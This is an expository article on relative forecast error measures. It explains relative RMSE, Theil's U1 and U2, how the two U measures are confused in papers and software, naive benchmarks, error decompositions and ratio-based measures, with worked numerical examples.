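# Relative Forecast Error Measures: Relative RMSE, Theil's U and When They Mislead

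## Forecast errors and naive forecasts

A relative error measure compares a forecaster's accuracy with that of a naive forecast, which follows a fixed simple rule, for example that tomorrow's share price will equal today's, or that the economy will grow next year at its past average rate. The naive forecast used for comparison is called the naive benchmark. The measure divides the size of the forecaster's errors by the size of the benchmark's errors on the same cases, so a result below one means that the forecaster was more accurate. Economists use such measures to judge forecasts of output and exchange rates, and developers of forecasting software use them for electricity demand and stock prices. The best-known are relative RMSE and Theil's U, named after the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil (1924–2000). Both depend on the benchmark as much as on the forecaster, so the numerator and denominator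 both need exact definitions.

### Errors, horizons and averages

Let $y_t$ be the value of a series in period $t$, and let $\hat{y}_{t+h}$ be a forecast of the value in period $t+h$ that someone makes in period $t$. The number $h$ is the horizon, meaning how many periods ahead the forecast looks. (Older work has other words for it: Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, called it the "span".) The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast:

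$$e_{t+h} = y_{t+h} - \hat{y}_{t+h}$$

A positive error means that the forecast was too low. With $n$ forecasts there are $n$ errors, and the usual ways to average them are the mean squared error, its square root, and the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2 \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}} \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i|$$

The MSE is in squared units, which are hard to interpret. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the units of the data, such as percentage points for growth rates or dollars for prices. The MAE is also in those units, but it gives large errors less weight. An error of 4 adds sixteen times as much to the MSE as an error of 1, but only four times as much to the MAE. Mincer and Zarnowitz chose squared error mainly because it is easy to work with mathematically, and they thought the extra weight on large errors was reasonable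 enough for economic forecasts.

The MSE equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The average error is the bias, the tendency to forecast too high or too low. A forecaster who is always 2 points too low has an RMSE of 2 and an error variance of zero, and could eliminate the error by adding 2 to every forecast.

### Scoring on data the forecaster has not seen

An out-of-sample evaluation scores forecasts on data that were not used to build or fit them. An analyst can easily break this requirement by accident, for example by computing the average growth of a series over 1990–2020 and then "forecasting" each of those years with it. The forecast for 1995 then contains information from 2015. The lecture slides *Evaluating forecast accuracy* make the same point about fitted values, which are often not true forecasts because the analyst estimated the parameters on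 all the data.

The usual remedy is to split the data in time order, fit on the early part and score on the late part. *4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026) describes an open-source forecasting program that does this by default. It reserves the last block of dates for a single test and estimates everything else on the earlier rows. Gogas defines leakage as the use, during training, of information that would not have been available when the forecast was made. In one check, Gogas used 80 rows of data with 120 predictors of pure noise, so no model could have real predictive ability. When the "best" predictors were picked on all the training rows before some of those rows were held back for validation, the model scored 0.77, where guessing earns 0.50. When the program repeated the picking each time without the held-back rows, the score fell to 0.42.

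A benchmark forecast should also use only data from before the period being forecast. Mincer and Zarnowitz fitted their extrapolations for 1953 on data for 1947–52, those for 1954 on data for 1947–53, and so on up to 1963. However, they acknowledged choosing how many past values to include after seeing the errors for the whole period. The benchmark therefore benefited slightly from hindsight, although they found that the choice made only a small difference.

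### Why an RMSE of two points means little

Whether an RMSE is good depends on how hard the series is to forecast. Suppose a forecaster of annual growth has an out-of-sample RMSE of 2 percentage points. If growth always stays between 2 and 4 per cent, this is a poor record, because a forecast of 3 per cent every year would never miss by more than 1 point. If growth swings between −10 and +10 per cent, the same RMSE is very good.

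Dividing by the level of the series doesn't solve this. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Summary Measures and Types of Error*, observed that a 2 per cent error is small for a series whose variations average 10 per cent and large for one whose variations average 1 per cent. In his data, American forecasters' annual forecasts of gross national product missed by $9–10 billion on average, or about 2 per cent of the total. But GNP itself changed by only about $22 billion in an average year, so the forecasters had removed slightly more than half of the error they would have made by assuming that next year's GNP would equal this year's. This is a decent result, but much less impressive than an error of 2 per cent sounds.

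Forecasts can look accurate and still be no better than a naive forecast. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) used linear regressions and two kinds of neural network to forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500. They scored the models on 966 trading days between September 2021 and July 2025. The RMSEs were between 54 and 59 index points, or around 1 per cent of an index that rose from about 4,500 to over 6,000. The correlation between forecast and actual closes was about 0.997. Repeating today's close as the forecast for tomorrow gave an RMSE of 53.16 and a correlation of 0.9973. No linear model did better than that, and no neural network did better on average over its 30 training runs.

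### Four naive forecasts

The rule that Sitaula and Opitz used is the no-change forecast. At any horizon, it takes the last observed value:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t$$

A second rule assumes the same growth as last period. If $y$ is the logarithm of the series, as it usually is for economic data, then $y_t - y_{t-1}$ is approximately last period's growth rate, and the rule extends it:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t + h\,(y_t - y_{t-1})$$

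The constant-growth forecast replaces the last change with the average of all past changes, $\hat{d}$:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t + h\,\hat{d}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{y_t - y_1}{t-1}$$

The fraction is so simple because the intermediate values cancel when one adds up the changes, and only the first and last observations remain. Lastly, the seasonal rule takes the value from the same season last year. With $m$ seasons in a year (12 for monthly data) and a horizon of up to one year, it is

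$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_{t+h-m}$$

Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, used the first three, labelling them N1, N2 and N2\*. He regarded such models as "minimal standards", useful for screening out poor forecasts but not for certifying good ones. *IND-Eval* (2026), a test of large pretrained forecasting models on industrial data, still uses the no-change and same-season forecasts as baselines. On its overall index of absolute error, the no-change forecast scored 1.22 against 1.00 for the same-season forecast, so naive forecasts can differ in accuracy by about a fifth.

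"No change" can mean that the level of a series stays the same, so growth is zero, or that its growth rate stays the same, so next year's growth equals this year's (the second rule above). Below, "no-change forecast" refers to whichever series the forecaster is predicting, so its meaning depends on whether that series is GNP or GNP growth.

### The random walk

Why should anyone expect a rule as lazy as "no change" to be hard to beat? The answer lies in a model of how some series move. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step:

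$$y_t = c + y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The steps $\varepsilon_t$ are independent of each other, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The constant $c$ is the drift, the average change per period. If $c = 0$ the walk has no drift and is as likely to have gone up as down, at least when the steps are symmetric. Adding up $h$ steps, as the appendix to *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) does for the driftless case, gives

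$$y_{t+h} = y_t + hc + \varepsilon_{t+1} + \dots + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

Now take any forecast $f$ that someone bases on the history of the series up to period $t$. Its expected squared error is

$$E\left[(y_{t+h} - f)^2\right] = h\sigma^2 + (y_t + hc - f)^2$$

The first term comes from future steps, so no choice of $f$ can reduce it. The second term is zero when $f = y_t + hc$ and positive otherwise. The best forecast under squared error is therefore $y_t + hc$, the constant-growth forecast, which becomes the no-change forecast $y_t$ when there is no drift. In practice forecasters have to estimate $c$, which adds error. Under absolute error the best forecast is the median of the possible outcomes, which is the same if the steps are symmetric but may differ if they are skewed.

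The proof also assumes that the forecaster knows only the series' past. Someone with advance information about the next step, from another series or another source, can beat the "no change" forecast even on a perfect random walk. Mincer and Zarnowitz similarly remarked that a series that is pure noise relative to its own past may still be predictable from other data.

The first term of the formula also shows that the best achievable MSE grows in proportion to $h$, and the RMSE in proportion to $\sqrt{h}$, so an RMSE cannot be interpreted without its horizon. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, illustrates this with the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the euro from January 1999 to August 2009. The daily changes had a standard deviation of 0.00775 dollars, an average of 0.00009, which is indistinguishable from zero drift, and almost no correlation from one day to the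 next. The standard error of the forecast for 20 trading days ahead is 0.035, $\sqrt{20}$ times the one-day figure.

Drift is harder to estimate. Nau puts the average monthly growth of the S&P 500 from 1950 to mid-2009 at 0.57 per cent, but growth was well above that in the 1950s and the index stagnated in the 1970s. Since $\hat{d}$ depends only on the first and last observations, the constant-growth forecast changes with the starting year the forecaster chooses.

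### Scoring the forecasters

Economists were testing predictions against naive models by 1942, when W. Braddock Hickman did so in a study of interest rates for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Theil turned the comparison into two indexes, which people still confuse, and helped make forecast evaluation a subject in its own right. At the National Bureau, Zarnowitz then collected the records of eight groups of American business forecasters and divided their RMSEs by those of naive models. For GNP in 1953–63, the ratios against the no-change forecast ran from 0.32 to 0.68. He and Jacob Mincer later treated Theil's index as one case of a more general ratio, the MSE of the forecast over the MSE of any extrapolation. They also replaced the naive rules with a more demanding benchmark, a regression of the series on its own past values. Three of the GNP records had ratios of 1.18, 0.33 and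 0.27 against it. In *Has Macro Forecasting Failed* (1992), Zarnowitz was still dividing forecasters' RMSEs by those of the same naive models, and the ratios he listed were all below one.

The 1.18 is the most instructive of the three. That group had underestimated GNP by almost $11 billion a year on average. Mincer and Zarnowitz regressed the actual values on the forecasts,

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta\,\hat{y}_t + v_t$$

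where a forecaster with no systematic error would have $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, and used the fitted line to correct the forecasts. They corrected the extrapolations in the same way. The ratio of the corrected MSEs was 0.82. So the forecasters did know something that the history of GNP did not contain, and had buried it under a pessimistic habit. The correction relies on hindsight, since the line was available only after the eleven years were over, and nobody could have applied exactly that correction in 1953.

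### Twelve years of growth

In this invented example, an economy grows at the rates in the second column below, in per cent a year. The naive benchmark is a constant-growth forecast of 3 per cent, the average growth rate before year 1. The competitor is a forecasting model. Each forecast is made at the end of the previous year, so the horizon is one year. Neither forecast uses any of the twelve outcomes before they occur, so the evaluation is out-of-sample.

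| Year | Actual growth | Benchmark | Error | Squared error | Model | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
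| 9 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 41 | 36 | 5 | 45 | 37 | 4 | 32 |

The benchmark's MSE is 45/12 = 3.75 and its RMSE is 1.94 percentage points. For the model the figures are 32/12 = 2.67 and 1.63. (The MAEs are closer together, at 1.58 and 1.50.) Dividing the model's RMSE by the benchmark's gives the relative RMSE:

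$$\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{benchmark}}} = \sqrt{\frac{32}{45}} \approx 0.84$$

The model's RMSE was 16 per cent smaller than that of a naive forecast of 3 every year, giving a relative RMSE of 0.84. This ratio alone may not show forecasting skill, because an apparent success can be false. Gogas simulated random walks, tried ten models on each and reported only the one that did best on the test set. That procedure produced a false forecasting success in 32 per cent of the simulated data sets.

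## Theil's two U coefficients and how they are confused

Many papers and forecasting programs report a number called "Theil's U" in place of a relative RMSE. Theil proposed two measures under that symbol, one in 1958 and another in 1966, and economists now label them U1 and U2. Signorell, in *Theil's U Index of Inequality*, the manual page for a function that computes both in the statistical language R, notes that the shared symbol has caused some confusion. Only U2 compares the forecaster with a naive forecast. A U2 of 0.84 means that the forecaster made smaller errors than a no-change forecast, whereas a U1 of 0.84 has no such meaning. (The "inequality" in the name is between forecasts and outcomes, not between incomes, and an unrelated measure of association between categories, which uses entropy, is also called Theil's U.)

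### The formula for U1

U1 divides the RMSE by the root mean square of the outcomes plus the root mean square of the forecasts, where a root mean square is the square root of the average squared value:

$$U_1 = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum y_t^2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum \hat{y}_t^2}}$$

U1 is 0 for perfect forecasts. Its largest possible value is 1, because the RMSE can't exceed the sum in the denominator, just as one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two put together. U1 reaches 1 if the forecasts are all zero and the outcomes are not, or the other way round. The formula doesn't include a naive forecast, so no value of U1 marks the point where a forecaster does as well as a naive forecast.

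### The formula for U2

U2 divides the forecaster's error by the error of a no-change forecast, after expressing both as fractions of the last observed value:

$$U_2 = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t \left(\dfrac{\hat{y}_{t+1} - y_{t+1}}{y_t}\right)^2}{\sum_t \left(\dfrac{y_{t+1} - y_t}{y_t}\right)^2}}$$

A forecaster who always predicts no change has $\hat{y}_{t+1} = y_t$, which makes the numerator and denominator of U2 equal, so U2 is exactly 1. Perfect forecasts give 0, as they do for U1, but U2 has no upper limit.

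Theil worked with changes. If $A$ is the actual relative change and $P$ is the predicted one, the formula becomes $\sqrt{\sum (P-A)^2 / \sum A^2}$. The no-change forecast is $P = 0$.

The same scale appears in Theil (1960), *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, which assessed 134 forecasts by the Dutch Central Planning Bureau for 1949–55. Theil considered a policy-maker who loses some welfare by acting on a wrong forecast. He defined the forecast's "failure" as that loss divided by the loss from assuming no change, so it was 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for a no-change forecast, with no upper limit. The Dutch forecasts captured about 70 per cent of the actual change on average. Theil calculated that if they had all understated the change by exactly 30 per cent, the failure would have been 0.09, which is the square of a U2 of 0.3. He explained that if a forecaster's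 failure can be expected to exceed 1, the policy-maker should ignore the forecast and assume no change.

Statisticians keep revising last year's value, so Theil measured the predicted change from the figure known when the forecast was made and the actual change from the revised one. He did this so that poor statistics about the past would not count against the forecaster. John Lehman and James Knowles, of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, objected in a published comment that a forecaster's imperfect knowledge of the base year can affect the forecast itself. They added that successive revisions produce several "actual" values, so the score depends partly on when someone computes it.

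### Relative changes against a plain ratio

If the analyst leaves out the division by $y_t$, U2 becomes the relative RMSE against a no-change forecast. The two versions can disagree, even about whether the forecaster beat the benchmark. Suppose a price rises from 10 to 14 in one month and, years later, from 100 to 110 in another, and that a forecaster predicted 12 and 122. The errors are 2 and 12, while the no-change forecast missed by 4 and 10. The plain ratio is

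$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2 + 12^2}{4^2 + 10^2}} = 1.13$$

As fractions of the starting price, the forecaster's errors are 20 and 12 per cent and the no-change errors are 40 and 10 per cent, so U2 in Theil's form is 0.57. The forecaster did worse than the naive forecast in money because of one bad month at a high price, but did much better in percentages, where the earlier month matters most. The two versions give almost the same answer for a series that stays near one level.

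In *Forecast evaluation output*, a post on the user forum of the econometrics program EViews, Maglin (2018) scored about 50 forecasts of one series and found no constant relationship between their RMSEs and their U2s. The relationship would have been constant if U2 were simply a forecast's RMSE divided by that of the no-change forecast, because the denominator is the same for every forecast of the same series over the same dates. Theil's U2 weights the errors differently from period to period, so one forecast can have a lower RMSE than another but a higher U2.

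The relative form also doesn't work well when the series can be at or near zero. A growth rate that goes from 1 to 4 per cent would count as a 300 per cent change, and one that starts from 0 has no defined relative change. For growth and inflation rates, plain differences make more sense.

In the twelve-year example from the previous section, the growth rates are already relative changes in the level of output, so they can be used directly as $A$ and $P$. The squares of the twelve actual growth rates sum to 183, so U2 is $\sqrt{32/183} = 0.42$ for the model and $\sqrt{45/183} = 0.50$ for the constant forecast of 3 per cent. The naive forecast in both cases is zero growth, which is easy to beat in an economy that grew by 3.4 per cent a year. Dividing 0.42 by 0.50 gives the relative RMSE of 0.84 again.

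### What is wrong with U1

In 1973 Bliemel, writing in a marketing journal, and the econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold separately criticised U1. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* illustrates the problem with ten invented outcomes that alternate between −1 and 1, as a measure of inventory changes might. One set of forecasts is zero in every period but the last, and its errors are 1 in the first nine periods and 0.9 in the tenth. Another set always predicts three times the outcome, so its error is 2 in every period.

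| Forecasts | MSE | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Three times the outcome | 4.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The near-zero forecasts are closer to the outcome in every single period, and both MSE and U2 favour them. U1 ranks them far behind. Their RMSE is about 1, the root mean square of the outcomes is 1, and the forecasts themselves add almost nothing to the denominator, so U1 comes out close to 1. The exaggerated forecasts double the RMSE but add 3 to the denominator, and their U1 is 2/(1 + 3). (The starting value is always −1 or 1, so in this example Theil's U2 and the plain ratio are the same.)

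Granger and Newbold's complaint, as Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, reports it, was that U1 is not a monotonic function of squared error. In other words, a forecast can have a larger squared error and still get a better U1. This doesn't depend on forecasts of zero. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1 and an unpredictable part with variance 3, both averaging zero. The best forecast under squared error is the predictable part. Its MSE is 3, the root mean squares of outcomes and forecasts are 2 and 1, and

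$$U_1 = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2 + 1} = 0.58$$

Doubling these forecasts raises the MSE to 4, but it also raises the root mean square of the forecasts to 2, so U1 falls to 2/(2 + 2) = 0.50. Doubling gives the lowest U1 of any multiplier, because in this setting U1 is lowest when the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes do. A forecaster judged on U1 could therefore get a better score by exaggerating.

U1 also varies greatly depending on whether the analyst uses levels or changes, a choice that Theil left open in 1958, according to Signorell. In the data of Mincer and Zarnowitz, the forecasters whose MSE was 1.18 times that of an autoregression had an RMSE of $16.7 billion for GNP, which averaged $458 billion. From the published means and standard deviations, their U1 is about 0.02 for the level of GNP and about 0.33 for its annual change. The forecasters were equally skilled in both calculations,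 but the denominator was much smaller for changes. The RMSE also differed slightly because of revisions to the base-year figures. A reader who saw only the 0.02 would overrate these forecasts, whose RMSE was about 0.58 times that of a no-change forecast of GNP.

For the twelve-year example, the root mean squares are 3.91 for the outcomes, 3.20 for the model's forecasts and 3.00 for the benchmark's:

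$$U_1^{\text{model}} = \frac{1.63}{3.91 + 3.20} = 0.23 \qquad U_1^{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1.94}{3.91 + 3.00} = 0.28$$

The naive benchmark has a U1 of 0.28, and almost any forecast of a series that stays mostly on one side of zero would also have a U1 below one. A U1 below one is therefore not evidence of skill.

### U1 under U2's name

*Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (Pratap, Pawar and Sengupta, 2025) contains an example of the confusion. The paper forecasts Indian inflation with models of the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and slack in the economy. It tests eight kinds of model, including linear regressions, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks, each with three versions of the Phillips curve, for a total of 24 entries. It compares these with a random walk, meaning a no-change forecast, over the last 24 quarters of data up to early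 2023.

In their appendix, Pratap and colleagues describe "Theil's U2" as a comparison with a naive no-change forecast, but the formula they print is U1, including its upper limit of 1. They then interpret values closer to 0 as a sign that the model beats the naive forecast. Their results show that they computed U1, not U2, because the random walk scores 0.09 one quarter ahead, when its U2 would have to be 1.

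None of the 24 entries beat the naive forecast at that horizon. The random walk's RMSE was 0.94 percentage points and the best model's was 1.05, a relative RMSE of 1.12. But the entries score between 0.10 and 0.27, so anyone who applied the usual threshold for U2 would conclude that all of them beat the naive forecast by a wide margin. Pratap and colleagues acknowledge in their text that the random walk was the most accurate one quarter ahead, but the mislabelled column could easily mislead someone who reads only the table.

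Four quarters ahead, their best models do beat the random walk. The lowest RMSE, from a method that builds decision trees one after another, is 0.87 against the random walk's 2.09, and 20 of the 24 entries have a lower RMSE than the random walk. The size of the gain is less certain, because the text gives the random walk's RMSE as 1.74 instead of 2.09. In addition, a random forest's RMSE is between 0.89 and 0.96 in the main results but 1.81 in a robustness check, level with two simple autoregressions.

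If a table of U1s includes the naive forecast, dividing each model's U1 by the naive forecast's U1 gives an approximate relative RMSE. In the Indian data, this gives 0.10/0.09, or about 1.1, one quarter ahead and 0.08/0.20 = 0.4 for the best models four quarters ahead, both close to the true relative RMSEs. The method is only approximate because the denominator of U1 depends on the forecasts. In the twelve-year example, it gives 0.82, while the true relative RMSE is 0.84.

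The same paper has a second benchmark problem, in its median relative absolute error (MdRAE), which divides each error by the naive forecast's error and takes the median. Pratap and colleagues divide by the change over one quarter at every horizon, but a naive (random walk) forecast made two quarters ahead misses by the change over two quarters, which is usually larger. The random walk's own MdRAE is therefore 1.00 at one quarter, 1.42 at two and 2.17 at three, and a model's MdRAE should be compared with those values rather than with 1. At four quarters, one random forest has an MdRAE of 1.24, which looks worse than the random walk because it is above 1, but the random walk's own MdRAE is 1.96.

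### Textbooks and software

The Economics Network points out that one standard textbook, by Pindyck and Rubinfeld, covers only U1, while another, by Makridakis and colleagues, covers only U2, so students taught from either book may think there is only one Theil's U. Agricultural economists were discussing the use of Theil's coefficients long before these editions came out. Leuthold published *On the Use of Theil's Inequality Coefficients* in 1975, and *Research Review* published a note on the coefficient's misuse, and a comment on that note, in 1982.

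Software adds to the confusion. The *Forecast Evaluation* part of the EViews user guide lists a single "Theil Inequality Coefficient". In the EViews forum thread *Forecast evaluation statistics*, a user asked about the separate U1 and U2 in the output. A staff member replied that the new measures were not yet documented and added, "I think there is only one definition of Theil's". Someone also complained in the thread that the help files still did not define U2.

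Other vendors describe U2 but interpret it badly. Oracle's *Theil's U*, a help page for the Crystal Ball forecasting software, correctly places the threshold at 1 but equates the naive forecast with "guessing". A no-change forecast is not a guess, and a U of 1 may be a respectable result for a series close to a random walk. John Galt's *Theil's Statistic*, from a supplier of planning software, describes the last observed value as the comparison forecast, which fits U2. It then calls a forecast with a score of 1 "completely inaccurate", which is closer to the interpretation of U1.

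Users can also go wrong on their own by entering levels in the formula $\sqrt{\sum (P-A)^2 / \sum A^2}$, where $P$ and $A$ should be predicted and actual changes. The denominator is then the root mean square of the level, not of the no-change errors. For a series that stays around 100 and moves by about 3 each period, the no-change forecast would score about 0.03 instead of 1.

Some evaluators also use "Theil's U" for the ratio of the forecaster's MSE to the MSE of a running average of past outcomes. The comparison is reasonable, and Mincer and Zarnowitz also allowed benchmarks other than no change, but the label is confusing because this ratio uses a different benchmark from U2 and omits the square root. In the twelve-year example, the MSE ratio against the past average is 32/45 = 0.71, the relative RMSE against the same benchmark is 0.84, and Theil's U2 is 0.42. A reader could find any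 of these three figures for the same forecasts under the heading "Theil's U".

### Splitting the error into parts

Neither U1 nor U2 shows what kind of errors a forecaster makes, or even whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. For this reason many programs print three "proportions" next to Theil's U, which are shares of the MSE that add up to 1. There are two versions. Let $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{f}$ be the averages of the outcomes and forecasts, $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ their standard deviations, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. EViews uses the bias, variance and covariance shares, which come from

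$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{f} - \bar{y})^2 + (\sigma_f - \sigma_y)^2 + 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma_f\sigma_y$$

The alternative has bias, regression and disturbance shares:

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{f} - \bar{y})^2 + (\sigma_f - \rho\sigma_y)^2 + (1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_y^2$$

The bias term is the same in both. The regression term depends on the slope of the line that Mincer and Zarnowitz fitted by regressing outcomes on forecasts. It is zero when the slope is 1, and positive when the forecaster could have reduced the error by stretching or shrinking the forecasts. The disturbance term is the part that no such correction can remove, so the ideal shares of bias, regression and disturbance are 0, 0 and 1.

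The usual advice for the variance share is also that it should be close to zero, meaning that the forecasts should vary as much as the outcomes. Granger and Newbold rejected this. A good forecast leaves out whatever is unpredictable, so it has to vary less than the outcome does. The earlier example with a predictable part of variance 1 and an unpredictable part of variance 3 makes the point:

| Forecast | MSE | Variance | Covariance | Regression | Disturbance |
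|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 3 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Best possible, doubled | 4 | 0% | 100% | 25% | 75% |

The variance and covariance shares make the best possible forecast look flawed and the exaggerated one look perfect, while the regression and disturbance shares describe both correctly. The two methods differ similarly on the Economics Network's near-zero forecasts, where the variance share is 96 per cent and the regression share is 9 per cent.

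For the model in the twelve-year example, the bias share is 4 per cent. The forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.86 points and the outcomes 1.89, which gives a variance share of 40 per cent. An analyst who relied on that figure might try to make the forecasts more variable. But the regression share is only 1 per cent and the disturbance share is 95 per cent, so increasing the forecasts' variability would have barely reduced the error.

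The shares can point to different remedies. Mincer and Zarnowitz found that 39 per cent of the MSE in one group's GNP forecasts came from bias and 5 per cent from the slope. These forecasters mainly needed to raise all their numbers. For a more accurate group, 5 per cent came from bias and 55 per cent from the slope, because its forecasts were too low when GNP was low and too high when it was high. But with eleven years of data, even an ideal forecaster would show some bias and some slope error by chance, so small shares are no reason to adjust the forecasts.

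### Checking which U it is

When the formula behind a "Theil's U" is unclear, the analyst can compute it for the naive forecast itself, which must have a U2 of 1. A student exercise in the Economics Network's *Understanding the construction and interpretation of forecast evaluation statistics* shows this with no-change forecasts of two series. Their squared, absolute and percentage errors all differ, but both have a U2 of exactly 1. The Indian inflation paper reports 0.09 for the random walk, which fails this check.

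The check cannot distinguish U1 from U2 if the program takes changes as its input, because a no-change forecast is then a column of zeros and both measures equal 1. Using forecasts of twice the actual change solves this. The errors are then as large as the changes, so U2 is 1 and U1 is one third.

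## Relative RMSE and the other error ratios

A relative RMSE of 0.90 means that the forecaster's RMSE was 10 per cent smaller than the benchmark's. Squaring 0.90 gives the MSE ratio, 0.81, and subtracting that from one gives the out-of-sample R², 0.19. A forecaster can therefore report the same forecasts as a 10 per cent gain or a 19 per cent gain, and both figures are correct. Percentage gains from two papers are comparable only if they refer to the same quantity.

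### Converting ratios into percentages

If $r$ is the relative RMSE, then

$$R^2_{\text{out-of-sample}} = 1 - r^2 = (1 - r)(1 + r)$$

The factor $1-r$ is the proportional cut in RMSE. The factor $1+r$ is close to 2 when $r$ is close to 1, so for small gains the R² is about twice that cut.

| Relative RMSE | Cut in RMSE | MSE ratio | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
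| 0.90 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.84 | 16% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.71 | 29% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.10 | −10% | 1.21 | −0.21 |

The model in the twelve-year example is in the third row. The negative R² in the last row means that the benchmark was more accurate out of sample. Readers who know R² from regressions may not expect a negative value, because R² cannot fall below zero on the fitting data if the regression has a constant term.

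Weather forecasters call one minus an error ratio a skill score. Their usual benchmarks are climatology, which is the long-run average for the place and date, and persistence, which is the no-change forecast. With the MSE, the skill score is the out-of-sample R². But the formula works with any error measure, so a relative RMSE of 0.90 gives a skill score of 0.19 on the MSE and 0.10 on the RMSE.

Hydrologists call the same formula the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1970 for models of river flow. Their benchmark is the average flow over the scoring period, which no forecaster could have known in advance. No other constant forecast has a smaller squared error, so the efficiency can't be higher than the R² against a constant chosen beforehand. In the twelve-year example, growth averaged 3.4 per cent, while the benchmark predicted 3 per cent. Using the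 average as the benchmark instead lowers the benchmark's sum of squared errors from 45 to 42.9, so the model's efficiency is 0.25, compared with an R² of 0.29.

None of these ratios measures absolute accuracy. A relative RMSE of 0.84 could come from a forecaster who misses by 1.63 points against a benchmark that misses by 1.94, or from one who misses by 16.3 points against 19.4. The model in the example beat its benchmark, but a finance ministry that needs to know next year's growth to within half a point can't rely on it. The S&P 500 forecasts in the first section have small errors but ratios no better than one. Analysts should therefore report the RMSE next to the ratio.

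### Dividing before or after averaging

Relative RMSE is a ratio of averages, and so is relative MAE, its equivalent for absolute errors. The alternative is to divide first, period by period, and then average the ratios. If $e_t$ is the forecaster's error and $e^*_t$ the benchmark's, the ratio for one period is $|r_t| = |e_t| / |e^*_t|$, and there are three common ways to average it:

$$\text{MRAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |r_t| \qquad \text{MdRAE} = \text{median}\,|r_t| \qquad \text{GMRAE} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} |r_t|\right)^{1/n}$$

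The mean, median and geometric mean relative absolute errors are averages of ratios, while Theil's U2 is a ratio of averages. In *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013) call the two groups "relative measures" and "relative error-based measures", which are easy to confuse.

In the twelve-year example, the ratios for years 1 to 12 are 1, 2, 0.5, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0.6, 1, 2, 0.5 and 1. The five measures come out as follows:

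| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Relative RMSE | √(32/45) | 0.84 |
| Relative MAE | 18/19 | 0.95 |
| MRAE | 13.6/12 | 1.13 |
| MdRAE | middle of the twelve ratios | 1.00 |
| GMRAE | twelfth root of 1.2 | 1.02 |

Depending on the error ratio, the same model over the same twelve years is 16 per cent better than the naive forecast, 5 per cent better, equally good, 2 per cent worse or 13 per cent worse.

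The disagreement comes mostly from year 8, when growth was 8 per cent. The benchmark missed by 5 points and the model by 3. Squared, the benchmark's miss becomes 25, more than half of its total squared error of 45, so the relative RMSE depends mainly on which forecast did better that year. In the relative MAE, year 8 supplies 5 of the benchmark's 19 points of error. In the averages of ratios, year 8 is one of twelve years, and its ratio of 0.6 counts for slightly less than the 0.5 in year 3, when the model missed by 1 point and the benchmark by 2. Outside year 8, the model did better than the benchmark in two years, worse in three and equally well in six.

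MRAE also penalises losses more than it rewards wins. An error twice the benchmark's gives a ratio of 2, which is 1 above parity, while an error half the benchmark's gives 0.5, which is only 0.5 below. Dividing the benchmark's errors by the model's instead gives an MRAE of 1.10, so by this measure each forecaster is worse than the other. The GMRAE doesn't have this defect, because swapping the roles turns 1.02 into its reciprocal, 0.98.

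The appropriate measure depends on how much damage errors of different sizes do. If one miss of 5 points does more damage than five misses of 1 point, the relative RMSE is the better guide. If the damage is proportional to the size of the error, the relative MAE is better. The averages of ratios measure how the forecaster compares with the benchmark in an ordinary period, whether or not that period was hard to forecast.

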